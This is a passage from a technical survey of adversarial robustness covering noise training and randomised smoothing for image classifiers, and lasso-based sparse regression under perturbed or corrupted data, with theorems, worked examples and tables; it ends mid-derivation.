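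The measured distance to the boundary is probably too large, because the attack followed a single gradient direction and may have missed shorter perturbations. A flat boundary at that distance would give about 0.003%, which is why the 41% looks inconsistent with the theorem. A flat boundary at about 60% of the measured distance would be enough to give a figure near 41%.

Random tests work when inputs lie extremely close to the boundary. In an example from Sutton and colleagues, two classes fill the two halves of a ball. As the dimension d grows, typical points lie within about 1/√d of the flat face between the halves, so the probability that a random perturbation of fixed length crosses it doesn't shrink to zero.

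### Training on noisy inputs

Adding noise to the training images is much cheaper than adversarial training, so it would be convenient if it had the same effect. Sutton and colleagues tried it on nine pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, with fresh uniform noise each time the network saw an image. Pixel values run from 0 to 1. Averaged over the nine pairs, the test results were:

| Noise added to each pixel value in training | Accuracy on clean images | Share of correctly classified images open to attack | Mean Euclidean length of the attacks |
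| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| none | 93% | 90% | 0.91 |
| up to ±0.1 | 92% | 94% | 0.51 |
| up to ±0.5 | 89% | 93% | 0.82 |
| up to ±1 | 84% | 90% | 1.01 |

Training with noise did not reduce the number of images that could be attacked, and it lowered accuracy. Attacks were shorter on networks trained with light noise, although the gradient attack may have worked better on those networks. Sutton and colleagues also doubt that the slightly longer attacks in the last row show greater robustness. Images near the boundary are the easiest to attack, and a less accurate network misclassifies more of them before any attack, so the average excludes them.

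Other experiments were more favourable. Ford and colleagues found that noise training moderately improved robustness to attack, though less than adversarial training did. Their networks had trouble learning the noisy task. One network trained with noise of σ = 0.15 classified 99.9% of noisy training images correctly but only 77.5% of noisy test images. *When adversarial examples are excusable* (Kindermans and Staats, 2022) avoided this problem by using an artificial visual task with practically unlimited training data. Restricting the attacker to realistic images removed 90% of adversarial errors, and training with Gaussian noise had a similar effect on unrestricted attacks. Most of the remaining errors were close to the true boundary, where people also find the images difficult.

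These results suggest that a shortage of data limits noise training, much as it limits adversarial training. But the experiments also differ in their networks, noise and attacks, so this explanation is a guess.

### Turning noise into a guarantee

Randomised smoothing uses noise at prediction time and gives a guarantee that noise training lacks. It turns any classifier f, called the base classifier, into a smoothed classifier g. To label an input x, g adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to x many times, runs f on each noisy copy and returns the most common label.

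Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved exactly how much robustness follows from the vote. If the top label has probability p_A under the noise and no other label has a probability above p_B, then g gives the same label everywhere within a Euclidean distance of

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

For example, σ = 0.5, p_A = 70% and p_B = 10% give R = 0.45. The number of classes doesn't appear in the formula.

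In the two-class proof, the worst base classifier consistent with p_A is again a half-space whose boundary is perpendicular to the adversary's move. Moving the input by a distance s lowers the top label's probability to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − s/σ) at worst. This probability stays above one half as long as s is less than σΦ⁻¹(p_A). This threshold is the two-class value of R and also Ford and colleagues' distance with μ = 1 − p_A.

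The formula gives a sufficient condition for robustness. Cohen and colleagues also proved that if p_A + p_B ≤ 1, then for any perturbation longer than R, some base classifier has the same p_A and p_B but a smoothed version that changes its label under that perturbation. Guaranteeing robustness over a larger radius therefore requires more information about f than these two probabilities.

Sutton and colleagues object that defences based on random noise need exponentially many samples because harmful noise is so rare. The objection is sound for using noise to search for attacks on f, but smoothing doesn't search for attacks. Its guarantee covers only g, so f can remain as easy to attack as before. The number of samples smoothing needs depends on R/σ, not the dimension. With 10,000 samples and a 0.1% chance of a false guarantee, even a unanimous vote shows only that p_A is at least 99.93%, so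 R can't exceed 3.2σ. A guarantee of 5σ would take about 24 million unanimous samples.

### The choice of noise level

A small σ therefore rules out large radii, while a large σ obscures the image. Certified accuracy is the share of images that a classifier labels correctly with a guarantee of at least the stated radius. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues' best ImageNet classifiers reached 49% at radius 0.5 and 37% at radius 1. Later work raised certified accuracy, partly by removing the noise with a diffusion model before classifying. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) reports 64.4% and 52.4% at the same radii for such a system.

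They also propose choosing σ separately for each image. The guarantee can fail if the adversary's change to the image also changes σ. *Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing* (2021) found that this problem gets worse as the dimension grows, under an earlier method of proof. Sun and colleagues prove that the guarantee survives if σ is constant within the certified radius. Their system uses one smoothed model to pick σ and certify that choice, then a second to label the image, and the final radius is the smaller of the two. For CIFAR-10, the certified accuracies at different radii are:

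| Noise level | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.25 | 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| σ = 0.25 | 86.6% | 57.0% | 35.3% | 0% | 0% |
| σ = 0.5 | 73.5% | 49.5% | 38.2% | 19.5% | 0% |
| σ = 1 | 48.0% | 32.2% | 25.2% | 14.5% | 4.9% |
| chosen for each image | 70.5% | 45.3% | 34.2% | 17.8% | 6.7% |

Choosing σ for each image gives useful guarantees at every radius, which no single noise level does. However, a fixed σ = 0.5 does slightly better at every listed radius up to 1.25, and choosing σ for each image makes certification take about 60% longer.

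The 57.0% accuracy at Euclidean radius 0.5 is below the 76% average for RobustBench models at the same radius, but the RobustBench figure is not guaranteed.

### Where smoothing fails in high dimension

R is a Euclidean distance, and its formula doesn't include the dimension. Cohen and colleagues add that people can still recognize the content of larger images with more noise per pixel, so σ can grow with resolution. *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) nevertheless describes a curse of dimensionality for Euclidean distance, citing an upper bound on R with a factor of 5/√d. This is misleading for Gaussian noise. The bound multiplies 5/√d by a typical noise length, which grows like σ√d, so the product stays near 5σ at any dimension.

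Smoothing gives weak guarantees in the ℓ∞ norm when the number of features d is large. Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020) proved in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* that the largest ℓ∞ radius smoothing can certify shrinks like 1/√d. For example, a base classifier might add up all the features and compare the sum with a threshold. Independent noise with standard deviation σ in each feature changes the sum by about σ√d. An adversary who moves every feature by ε in the same direction changes it by εd, which matches the effect of the noise once ε reaches σ/√d.

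This impossibility result covers any symmetric, continuous noise that is independent and identically distributed across features. If p_A = 99% and p_B = 1%, no such noise with variance σ² can certify an ℓ∞ radius above 7.1σ/√d. Gaussian noise achieves 2.33σ/√d, so a better distribution could increase the radius by at most a factor of about three. Some distributions are much worse, such as uniform noise in each feature, for which even the Euclidean radius shrinks like 1/√d.

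Certifying the usual ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 with p_A = 99% requires Gaussian noise of σ = 0.75 on CIFAR-10 and σ = 5.2 on 224 by 224 pixel photographs. The larger value is about five times the range from black to white, and no classifier could recognise anything under that much noise.

Even under the Euclidean norm, smoothing can fail if the base classifier assigns a label only within a small region. *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* (2020) illustrates this with a ball-shaped region. In 30 dimensions, the certified radius at the centre of the ball falls to zero at σ = 0.184, because more than half of the noisy copies then land outside the ball. For a ball of the same size in 3,072 dimensions, the radius falls to zero at σ = 0.018. Training the base classifier on noisy images, or removing the noise before classification, helps because it makes these regions larger.

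The other obstacle is computation. *LipNeXt* (2026) criticises smoothing for needing thousands to tens of thousands of network evaluations per image and for leaving a small chance of a false guarantee. It instead uses a network with a fixed limit on how much the output can change for a given change in the input. This gives a guarantee without sampling, and the method now extends to networks with billions of parameters. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) keeps smoothing but replaces much of the sampling with a calculation based on a local linear approximation of the network. This made certification nearly ten times faster and raised certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The original method is still used as a reference. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (November 2026) certifies CIFAR-10 images with the 2019 formula,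 using σ = 0.25 and 10,000 noisy copies of each image.

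## Sparse regression trained on perturbed features

In sparse regression, noise in the training features can change which features the fitted model uses. An adversary can perturb every training example a little or replace a fraction of them. Both attacks can cause errors that more data doesn't remove.

### The lasso and support recovery

Write w* for the vector of the d true coefficients, only k of which are nonzero. The lasso estimates it by solving

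minimise over w: (1/2n) Σᵢ (yᵢ − wᵀxᵢ)² + λ Σⱼ |wⱼ|.

With independent features of variance 1 and plenty of data, the lasso moves each least-squares coefficient towards zero by λ, stopping at zero. At λ = 0.1, a coefficient of 0.5 becomes 0.4 and one of 0.08 becomes zero. Support recovery succeeds if the k relevant features get nonzero coefficients with the right signs and all the others get zero.

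Correlated features can prevent this. Suppose two independent relevant features of variance 1 both have positive coefficients, and an irrelevant third feature equals 0.6 times their sum, plus independent noise. One unit of weight on the third feature can replace 0.6 units on each of the other two, which lowers the penalty by 0.2λ. The lasso therefore selects the third feature even with unlimited data.

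The mutual incoherence assumption rules this out. If we predict any irrelevant feature from the relevant ones by least squares, the absolute values of the coefficients must sum to at most 1 − γ for some γ > 0. In the example, they sum to 1.2.

Wainwright, in *Sharp thresholds for high-dimensional and noisy recovery of sparsity*, worked out how many clean examples the lasso needs when the features are independent Gaussians of equal variance. The threshold is

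n = 2k log(d − k) + k + 1,

or about 149 examples for 10 relevant features among 1,000. If n exceeds the threshold by a fixed proportion, the probability of support recovery tends to 1 as the problem grows, as long as the nonzero coefficients aren't too small. If n falls short by a fixed proportion, the probability tends to zero. The first result is a sufficient condition. The second is an impossibility result, but only for the lasso.

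### A model with no clean features

Maurya and Honorio (2022), in *A Theoretical Study of The Effects of Adversarial Attacks on Sparse Regression*, asked what happens when the learner never sees a clean feature vector. The response still depends on the clean features x*, but the learner observes

x = x* + e and y = w*ᵀx* + noise.

The perturbation e may depend on x* in the same example, but it must have mean zero and be independent across examples. It must also be bounded or at least sub-Gaussian, meaning that large values are about as rare as under a normal distribution.

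The justification for assuming zero-mean perturbations is that some other attacks would reveal the support, the set of relevant features. If the adversary shifts the average of only the relevant features, or only the irrelevant ones, the learner can identify the support from the feature averages with on the order of log d examples. Subtracting each feature's average removes any constant shift anyway, so this assumption restricts the adversary only slightly. Independence is a stronger restriction because it prevents the adversary from inspecting the whole training set and coordinating its changes, as the nasty adversary in classification could.

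### The theorem and its proof

The theorem makes two assumptions about the features. The clean features must have an invertible covariance matrix, and the perturbed features must satisfy mutual incoherence with some margin γ. If n is at least a constant times k² log d, and

λ ≥ max{ 16b/γ, (q₁σ_y/γ)·√(2 log d/n), (16q/γ)·√(4 log d/n) },

then, with probability at least 1 − O(1/d):

- every irrelevant feature gets a coefficient of zero;
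- the lasso has a unique solution;
- each relevant coefficient is within F = 1.5·G·λ(1 + γ/4) of its true value;
- each relevant coefficient is nonzero and has the right sign, provided that the smallest true one is at least 2F.

Here σ_y is the noise level of the response, and q₁ grows with the largest eigenvalues of the covariance matrices of the clean features and the perturbation. G is the largest absolute row sum in the inverse covariance matrix of the observed relevant features. Both b and q describe the attack through eᵀw*, the error in the response that the perturbation causes when the learner uses the true coefficients. The bias term b is the largest absolute covariance between eᵀw* and any observed feature, and q is proportional to the standard deviation of eᵀw*.

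The proof uses the primal-dual witness method. It first solves the lasso with only the relevant features, as if the support were known. For each irrelevant feature, it then computes z, the average product of that feature and the residuals, divided by λ. If every z lies strictly between −1 and 1, using an irrelevant feature would not lower the lasso objective, so the restricted solution also solves the full problem.

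Each z has two parts, one from the penalty and one from noise. The penalty shrinks the relevant coefficients, which leaves some of their signal in the residuals. Mutual incoherence limits this part to 1 − γ on the full distribution. In a finite sample, errors in the estimated covariances raise the limit by γ/16 + γ/8 + γ/16, to 1 − 3γ/4. The proof splits the noise part into one piece for the response noise and two for the perturbation, and the condition on λ keeps each piece below γ/8. Together, the two parts make z at most 1 − 3γ/8 in absolute value, which is less than 1.

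The factor k² comes from the covariance estimates. The proof bounds each sum of k estimation errors by k times the largest error, so each error must be of order 1/k. Since the errors shrink like √(log d/n), this takes on the order of k² log d examples.

For Gaussian perturbations, Maurya and Honorio need only on the order of k log d samples, because they can write each irrelevant feature as a linear combination of the relevant ones plus independent noise and don't have to treat the k errors separately. This result also assumes that the clean features are Gaussian. It adds the covariance matrices of the clean features and the perturbation, which is valid only if the two are uncorrelated.

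Both results give sufficient conditions. Maurya and Honorio don't prove that the lasso fails with fewer than k² log d examples, and they acknowledge that it may succeed where their guarantee doesn't apply, although they describe their analysis as identifying fundamental limits. Their theorem for sub-Gaussian features requires k² log d examples even when the perturbation is zero, whereas Wainwright's k log d result is for Gaussian features, so the increase from k to k² doesn't measure the adversary's power.

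### How the adversary raises the penalty

Perturbing features that have no effect on the response can increase the number of examples that suffices for sparse regression. This number grows with the square of the largest scale among the irrelevant features, so doubling that scale quadruples it. A learner can undo this particular effect by rescaling all the features to variance 1.

A more harmful attack makes an irrelevant feature resemble the relevant ones. Suppose there are 100 independent relevant features of variance 1, and the adversary adds 0.012 times each of them to one irrelevant feature, with signs that match the true coefficients. The perturbation has a standard deviation of only 0.12, but the coefficients in the incoherence condition now sum to 1.2. The lasso therefore selects the irrelevant feature at any λ small enough to keep all the relevant ones, and more data don't help. Ordinary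 least squares with more examples than features would still find the true coefficients, because the relevant features are clean. The theorem doesn't cover this attack because it assumes that γ stays positive for the perturbed features.

Attacks on the relevant features have their effect through q and b. For a fixed total variance, eᵀw* varies most when the perturbation points along w*. With 20 relevant features, its variance is then 20 times what it would be if the perturbation were spread evenly. Keeping the third term in the condition on λ at the same size then takes roughly 20 times as many examples. If λ is raised instead, the lasso may set some coefficients to zero when their true values are small but nonzero.

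Extra noise can also help the learner, because noise that affects the relevant features in every direction makes their covariance matrix easier to invert and a unique solution easier to guarantee. Maurya and Honorio therefore advise the adversary to leave some direction almost unperturbed.

### The bias that more data do not remove

The second and third terms in the condition on λ shrink as n grows, but 16b/γ doesn't. Maurya and Honorio treat b = 0 as the case in which the learner can overcome the attack by collecting more data. That case excludes noise on a relevant feature, even noise independent of the clean value, because the observed feature contains the noise and is therefore correlated with it.

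Take one feature of variance 1 and add independent noise of variance 0.25. The observed feature has variance 1.25, but its covariance with the response is unchanged. The least-squares slope therefore tends to 1/1.25 = 0.8 of the true slope, however many examples there are. An adversary with the same variance can do more damage by making the perturbation depend on the clean value:

| Covariance of the perturbation with the clean feature | Limit of the slope, as a multiple of the truth | b, as a multiple of the true slope |
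| --- | --- | --- |
| −0.5 | 2 | 0.25 |
| −0.25 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 (independent noise) | 0.8 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.75 |

The slope is right only in the second row, where the perturbation is uncorrelated with the observed value. For example, if a study records each person's pollution exposure as the average for their town, the recording error is uncorrelated with the recorded value. An instrument with random errors produces the case in the third row.

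Bias in one coefficient can also make an irrelevant feature look relevant. Suppose y equals x₁ plus noise, and x₂ is irrelevant but has correlation 0.5 with x₁. Both features have variance 1, and the training data contain x₁ with added independent noise of variance 0.25. With unlimited data, least squares gives x₁ a coefficient of 0.75 and x₂ a coefficient of 0.125, because x₂ carries information about the clean x₁ that is missing from the noisy version. The lasso sets the coefficient of x₂ to zero only if λ is at least 1/6. The usual choice is a penalty that shrinks towards zero as the sample grows, which eventually gives x₂ a nonzero coefficient.

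No other method can solve this problem from the data alone. If all the variables are Gaussian, clean features with true coefficients of 0.75 and 0.125 and slightly more response noise produce the same distribution of data as the perturbed features. This second explanation has two relevant features instead of one. A learner that doesn't know the noise levels can't tell which explanation is correct, so it can't be sure of recovering the support unless the nonzero coefficients are large compared with the bias. Unlike the theorem of Maurya and Honorio, this argument is an impossibility result.

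Their constants are far from tight. In this example b = 0.25 and γ = 0.6, so the theorem requires λ ≥ 6.7, but the lasso sets both coefficients to zero for any λ above 1. With independent features, independent noise and true coefficients of equal size, the guarantee of correct signs requires the noise's standard deviation to be at most about 13% of the clean feature's. The lasso itself tolerates much more noise in that case, because the noise shrinks all the coefficients by the same factor and shifts no weight onto irrelevant features.

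### What the experiments tested

The main simulations of Maurya and Honorio used independent features of variance 1. Of these, 20 were relevant, with coefficients between 0.1 and 1 in absolute value. The perturbation was independent Gaussian noise on every feature. They ran each setting 200 times and recorded when the lasso always found the right support:

| Standard deviation of the perturbation | n/log d at which every run succeeded | n for d = 512 |
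| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 275 | about 1,700 |
| 0.1 | 1,150 | about 7,200 |
| 0.2 | 4,600 | about 28,700 |

Doubling the perturbation quadrupled the number of examples needed, in line with the q term. The success curves for 128, 256 and 512 features coincided when n was divided by log d, which supports the logarithmic dependence on d. But k was always 20, so the simulations can't show whether the number of examples needed grows like k or k².

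Maurya and Honorio also can't have used the penalty that the theorem requires, although they report setting λ to twice the theoretical minimum. With noise of standard deviation 0.1, b is about 0.01, so this λ would be about 0.3 or more. A penalty that large would have deleted at least one relevant coefficient in over 99% of runs. Elsewhere in the paper, they say that in practice they choose λ of order √(log d/n), which omits the bias.

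The lasso also succeeded in two further simulations with less regular perturbations. In one, half of the perturbations were the clean feature vector, rescaled and given a random sign, so they had zero covariance with the clean features on average. They were also weak, each with a total length of 0.1, or less than 0.01 per feature, compared with 0.1 per feature in the main runs.

Maurya and Honorio tested the lasso on real data, using 276 features of 52,397 blog posts to predict the number of comments. The sets of features it chose before and after perturbation agreed closely, with an F1 score between 0.94 and 0.95, where 1 means identical sets. The choice was therefore stable, but the true support for these data is unknown. All the perturbations in the paper were random, and no experiment searched for the most harmful one.

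### Correcting for noise of known size

Statisticians have long studied this problem as measurement error, or errors in variables. If the noise is independent of the clean features and its covariance matrix Σ_e is known, the learner can subtract the bias. The lasso depends on the features through the matrix XᵀX/n, which noise inflates by Σ_e on average. The corrected lasso uses XᵀX/n − Σ_e instead. In the one-feature example, this changes 1.25 back to 1, which corrects the slope. In the two-feature example, it restores the coefficients 1 and 0.

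*Measurement Error in Lasso* (Sørensen, 2012) compares the corrected and uncorrected lasso. With large samples, the corrected lasso selects the right features under conditions very similar to those for clean data, while the uncorrected lasso needs much stricter conditions on the correlations between features. In simulations, the corrected lasso selected fewer irrelevant features and about as many relevant ones.

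When there are more features than examples, XᵀX/n has some zero eigenvalues. The subtraction makes these negative, and the problem is no longer convex. Loh and Wainwright, in *High-dimensional regression with noisy and missing data* (2011), worked with the nonconvex problem directly and proved guarantees for it. *CoCoLasso for High-dimensional Error-in-variables Regression* (2015) replaces the corrected matrix with the closest one that has no negative eigenvalues, so that standard lasso software can solve the problem.

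These corrections are designed for noise, and an adversary can choose perturbations that make them increase the error. If the perturbation has variance 0.25 and a covariance of −0.4 with the clean feature, the uncorrected slope is 1.33 times the true slope. Subtracting 0.25 from the observed variance raises the estimate to 3 times the true slope.

### An adversary who replaces whole examples

The other training-time adversary leaves most examples clean and replaces a fraction η with arbitrary data. A single extreme response value can move the lasso's coefficients arbitrarily far, just as a single extreme point can move a mean.

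Gao (2017), in *Robust Regression via Mutivariate Regression Depth*, found the best possible error for Gaussian features under Huber contamination. With response noise of standard deviation σ, the squared prediction error is, up to constants,

σ²·max{ k log(ed/k)/n, η² },

where e is the base of the natural logarithm. No estimator can do better, and Gao's estimator achieves it. More data reduce the first term but not the second. With k = 10, d = 1,000 and n = 10,000, the second term takes over once the adversary controls more than about 750 examples.

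The floor of order ση has the same cause as the floors in classification, where two rules produced the same corrupted data. If η = 1% and there is one feature of variance 1, slopes of 0 and 0.03σ give such similar clean data that the adversary can make the corrupted data identical. No method can then determine whether the feature is relevant.

This error floor disappears when the response has no noise. *High Dimensional Robust Sparse Regression* (2018) notes that an exhaustive search can then recover the coefficients exactly, despite the corrupted examples. Perturbed features would still bias the estimate, with independent feature noise of variance 0.25 reducing the slope to 0.8 times its true value.

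Gao's estimator selects coefficients that balance the residuals. With the right coefficients, positive and negative residuals are equally common on both sides of any direction in feature space. For each candidate set of coefficients, the estimator finds the sparse direction with the worst imbalance, then selects the candidate whose worst imbalance is smallest. It uses only signs, so an extreme value has no more influence than any other. But nobody knows how to carry out this search efficiently in high dimensions.

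If the adversary can change only the responses, an efficient solution is to replace the squared loss in the lasso with the Huber loss, which is quadratic for small residuals and linear for large ones. This limits the influence of each response. *Robust Sparse Regression with Non-Isotropic Designs* (Liu and Novikov, 2024) cites a proof that the error is then within a factor of about log(1/η) of the floor. Corrupted features are harder to handle because an example's influence is also proportional to its feature values.

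Efficient algorithms deal with corrupted features by filtering. False examples that bias the estimate also tend to create unusually high variance along some sparse direction. The algorithm looks for such a direction, removes the examples that contribute most to the variance, and repeats. *High Dimensional Robust Sparse Regression* presented the first efficient method to withstand a constant fraction of arbitrary outliers in both features and responses. Sasai and Fujisawa (2022), in *Outlier Robust and Sparse Estimation of Linear Regression Coefficients*, achieved near-optimal error even with heavy-tailed response noise, when the feature covariance matrix is known.

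Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Sparse Estimation for Gaussians with Optimal Error under Huber Contamination*, reached the optimal order ση for independent Gaussian features of variance 1, provided that the coefficient vector's length is at most a constant times σ. Liu and Novikov allow heavy-tailed features with an unknown covariance matrix and an adversary who inspects the sample first. The table omits constants and logarithmic factors and sets σ = 1:

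| Method | Error | Examples that suffice | Both at k = 10, η = 1% | Efficient? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gao | η | k/η² | 0.01 with 100,000 | no |
| Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues | η | k²/η² | 0.01 with 1 million | yes |
| Liu and Novikov, first method | √η | k²/η | 0.1 with 10,000 | yes |
| Liu and Novikov, second method | η^(3/4) | k⁴/η³ | 0.03 with 10 billion | yes |

For features with lighter tails, such as Gaussians, Liu and Novikov's first method needs only k² + k/η examples (about 1,100 here), and their second needs only k⁴ + k/η^(3/2) (about 20,000). The second method also requires a bound on the features' fourth moments that an efficient algorithm can verify, which Gaussians satisfy.

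These theorems bound the estimation error but don't directly cover recovery of the support. A small error also identifies the relevant features if every nonzero coefficient is more than twice the error bound in magnitude, because the learner can set to zero every estimate whose magnitude is no larger than the bound.

### Does efficiency cost a factor of k?

With independent Gaussian features and no corruption, the lasso is efficient and needs only on the order of k log d examples. When a fraction η of the examples is corrupted, the number needed grows with k² for all known efficient methods, but only with k for exhaustive search. The extra factor of k comes from the filter. Finding the sparse direction with the highest variance is computationally hard, so efficient filters search a larger set of matrices instead. A direction with k nonzero coordinates corresponds to a matrix with k² nonzero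 entries, and the sample must be large enough to keep the estimation noise small in all of them.

Nobody has proved that every efficient algorithm needs k² examples, but two kinds of evidence suggest it. One concerns statistical query algorithms, which use only estimates of averages over the distribution. *Statistical Query Lower Bounds for Robust Estimation of High-dimensional Gaussians* (2016) showed that these algorithms need nearly k² examples to estimate a sparse mean from corrupted data. Liu and Novikov extended this to regression. With fewer than k^1.99 examples, a statistical query algorithm needs more than polynomially many queries to reach even a small constant error. If the covariance matrix is unknown, the same holds with fewer than k^3.99 examples for any error much smaller than √η. These results cover only statistical query algorithms, at corruption rates that fall very slowly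 as d grows.

The other kind of lower bound covers all efficient algorithms but depends on an unproven conjecture. In the planted clique problem, the task is to detect a group of mutually connected vertices hidden in a random graph. Brennan and Bresler (2020), in *Reducibility and Statistical-Computational Gaps from Secret Leakage*, assume that a variant of this problem stays hard even when a little information about the hidden group is revealed. They show how to turn such a graph into a corrupted sparse regression problem, so an efficient algorithm that reached error t with far fewer than k²η²/t⁴ examples would also solve the graph problem. At the optimal error, t = η, this bound is k²/η² examples.

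Brennan and Bresler's proof applies only when k is much smaller than n^(1/6), which also forces η to be at most about n^(−1/3). With a million examples, this means fewer than 10 relevant features and at most about 1% corruption. They think the restriction comes from their method of proof. The statistical query results apply only at much higher corruption rates, so the two kinds of evidence cover different parts of the problem.

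The k² in Maurya and Honorio's theorem is unrelated to this one. It comes from a step in the analysis of the lasso, and there is no comparable evidence that an efficient algorithm needs it.

When features are strongly correlated, efficient algorithms may need far more data even without an adversary. *Sparse Linear Regression is Easy on Random Supports* (2025) describes an exponential gap between the number of examples that suffices in principle and the number that known efficient algorithms need, with partial evidence that efficient algorithms must use on the order of d examples. The paper finds the problem easier when the relevant features are chosen at random, but that assumption would presumably fail if an adversary controlled the correlations.

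### Results from 2026

Two papers from 2026 study ordinary regression, where all d coefficients may be nonzero, so their results don't transfer directly to the sparse case.

Diakonikolas, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Regression with Adaptive Contamination in Response*, keep the features clean and let an adversary replace each response with probability η. Earlier work had suggested that clean features don't lower the floor of order ση. They found that the optimal error is of order

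σ·( √(d/n) + η/√log(nη²/d + e) ),

which tends to zero as n/d grows, even at a constant corruption rate. At η = 10% and a million examples per feature, the second term is about 0.033σ instead of 0.1σ, ignoring constants. With one feature, the method is to discard every example where the feature is small and run a median regression on the rest. A given error in the slope changes the predicted response more when the feature is large, so corrupted responses can hide only a smaller error there.

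The gain disappears if the adversary also chooses which responses to corrupt. It may also be impractical to achieve in high dimensions, where the optimal method has to search all directions. Diakonikolas, Gao and colleagues show that any statistical query algorithm that improves on the order ση needs exponentially many queries or exponentially precise ones.

When the covariance matrix of the features is unknown, an algorithm's error can depend on the matrix's condition number κ, the ratio of its largest to its smallest eigenvalue. In *On efficient robust regression with subquadratic samples*, Adil, Błasiok and colleagues (2026) let the adversary corrupt features as well as responses. Their fast algorithm for Gaussian features needs on the order of d/η⁴ examples and has an error of order σ√(ηκ), but it works only if ηκ is below some constant. At η = 1% and κ = 9, the error is about 0.3σ, while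 an inefficient method could reach about 0.01σ. Slower algorithms avoid the dependence on κ but need on the order of d² examples. Adil and colleagues also give evidence that efficient algorithms with few examples cannot avoid the restriction on ηκ. If ηκ is large, algorithms based on low-degree polynomials of the data may do little better than always predicting zero unless n is at least of order min(dη²κ², η²d²), up to logarithmic factors.

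Recent progress on sparse problems has mainly been in speed. *Fast Algorithms for Sparse PCA and Robust Sparse Estimation* (September 2026) gives a way to estimate a sparse mean from corrupted data in time that grows quadratically with d, for much broader families of distributions than Gaussians. The method still needs on the order of k² examples, which the paper describes as the conjectured optimum for efficient algorithms. It presents similar speed-ups for sparse regression as expected but doesn't prove them.

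## Sparse regression with perturbed inputs at prediction time

When the training data are clean and the adversary perturbs features only at prediction time, the worst attack on a linear predictor has a simple formula. The learner can therefore train against the exact worst case, which is impossible with a neural network.

### The worst-case error of a linear predictor

Take a linear predictor with weights w and an input x with true response y. Its residual is y − xᵀw. If the adversary may move each feature by at most ε, the most harmful attack moves every feature by the full ε, in whichever direction pushes the prediction further from y. Feature j then adds ε|wⱼ| to the size of the residual. The worst squared error is

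(|y − xᵀw| + ε‖w‖₁)²,

where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights.

Suppose a regression problem has d = 100 independent features of variance 1, and ε = 0.1. A predictor with a single weight of 1 has ‖w‖₁ = 1, so the attack adds 0.1 to the absolute residual. A predictor with 100 weights of 0.1 has the same Euclidean length but ‖w‖₁ = 10, so the attack adds 1.0. If each predictor has the true weights for its own problem and the response noise is normal with standard deviation 0.5, both have a mean squared error of 0.25 on clean inputs. Under attack, the error is 0.34 for the sparse predictor and 2.05 for the dense one.

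The advantage of sparsity depends on the type of attack. *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* (Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues, 2023) gives the formula for any norm. The attack adds ε times the dual norm of the weight vector w to the absolute error. The dual norm is the largest change in the prediction that a perturbation of size 1 can cause, which for a Euclidean attack is the Euclidean length of w. If the adversary may change m features by up to b each, the attack adds b times the sum of the m largest absolute weights.

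| Attack | Added to the residual, one weight of 1 | Added to the residual, a hundred weights of 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Every feature by up to 0.1 (ℓ∞) | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Total Euclidean length up to 0.1 (ℓ2) | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Any one feature by up to 1 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Any ten features by up to 1 each | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Sparsity helps against the ℓ∞ attack, makes no difference against the Euclidean one, and hurts against an adversary that can change one feature of its choice. If that adversary could change the feature by any amount, both sparse and dense predictors could have arbitrarily large errors. A sparse predictor has an advantage if the adversary can change only certain features, because the predictor may not use them.

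### Why adversarial training behaves like the lasso

Expanding the square in the adversarial training loss and dividing by 2 gives

(1/2n) Σᵢ (yᵢ − wᵀxᵢ)² + ε·r̄·‖w‖₁ + ε²‖w‖₁²/2,

where r̄ is the mean absolute residual. When ε is small, this is nearly the lasso with penalty λ = ε·r̄. The main difference is that r̄ depends on w, so the penalty is larger when the model fits badly and disappears when it fits perfectly.

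Ribeiro and colleagues compared the two methods on data from 442 diabetes patients with ten features, and the coefficients followed almost the same paths when ε and λ were varied. They prove that the solutions coincide exactly when the responses are positive, each feature averages zero, and the weights are small enough that no prediction can exceed its response. All the residuals are then positive, so r̄ equals the average response whatever w is. The penalty therefore depends only on ‖w‖₁, so every solution is a lasso solution for some λ, although no simple formula gives that λ from ε.

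The two methods differ most at small ε. If there are at least as many features as examples and the rows of the training matrix X are linearly independent, some weights fit every response exactly. Ribeiro and colleagues prove that adversarial training selects the exact fit with the smallest ‖w‖₁ if and only if ε is at most

1/(n·max |αᵢ|),

where α maximises αᵀy subject to no entry of Xᵀα exceeding 1 in absolute value. The lasso reaches an exact fit only in the limit as λ goes to zero. At the other extreme, adversarial training sets all weights to zero if and only if ε is at least ‖Xᵀy‖∞/‖y‖₁, the largest absolute entry of Xᵀy divided by the sum of the absolute responses.

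Two training examples are enough to show both thresholds. Let the inputs be (1, 0) and (0, 1), with responses 3 and 1. The only exact fit is w = (3, 1).

| Radius ε | Weights from adversarial training |
| --- | --- |
| below 0.5 | (3, 1) |
| just above 0.5 | close to (2, 0) |
| 0.6 | (1.15, 0) |
| 0.75 or more | (0, 0) |

At ε = 0.5, the solution jumps from (3, 1) to (2, 0), which removes the second feature. The lasso solution is (3 − 2λ, 1 − 2λ), with negative values replaced by zero, so it changes gradually as λ increases.

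Below the interpolation threshold, a model trained against an attack still fits noise, but the attack affects which exact fit it learns. Training against a Euclidean attack gives the exact fit with the smallest Euclidean norm, and Ribeiro and colleagues' bound on how much an ℓ∞ attack can harm that model grows with √d.

### A radius that doesn't depend on the noise level

The lasso needs a penalty large enough to ignore chance correlations between the noise and the features. If e is the vector of response noise, λ must be at least a constant times ‖Xᵀe‖∞/n. This doubles when the noise doubles, so the learner has to know or estimate the noise level. In adversarial training, λ is roughly ε‖e‖₁/n, and the condition becomes

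ε ≥ constant × ‖Xᵀe‖∞/‖e‖₁.

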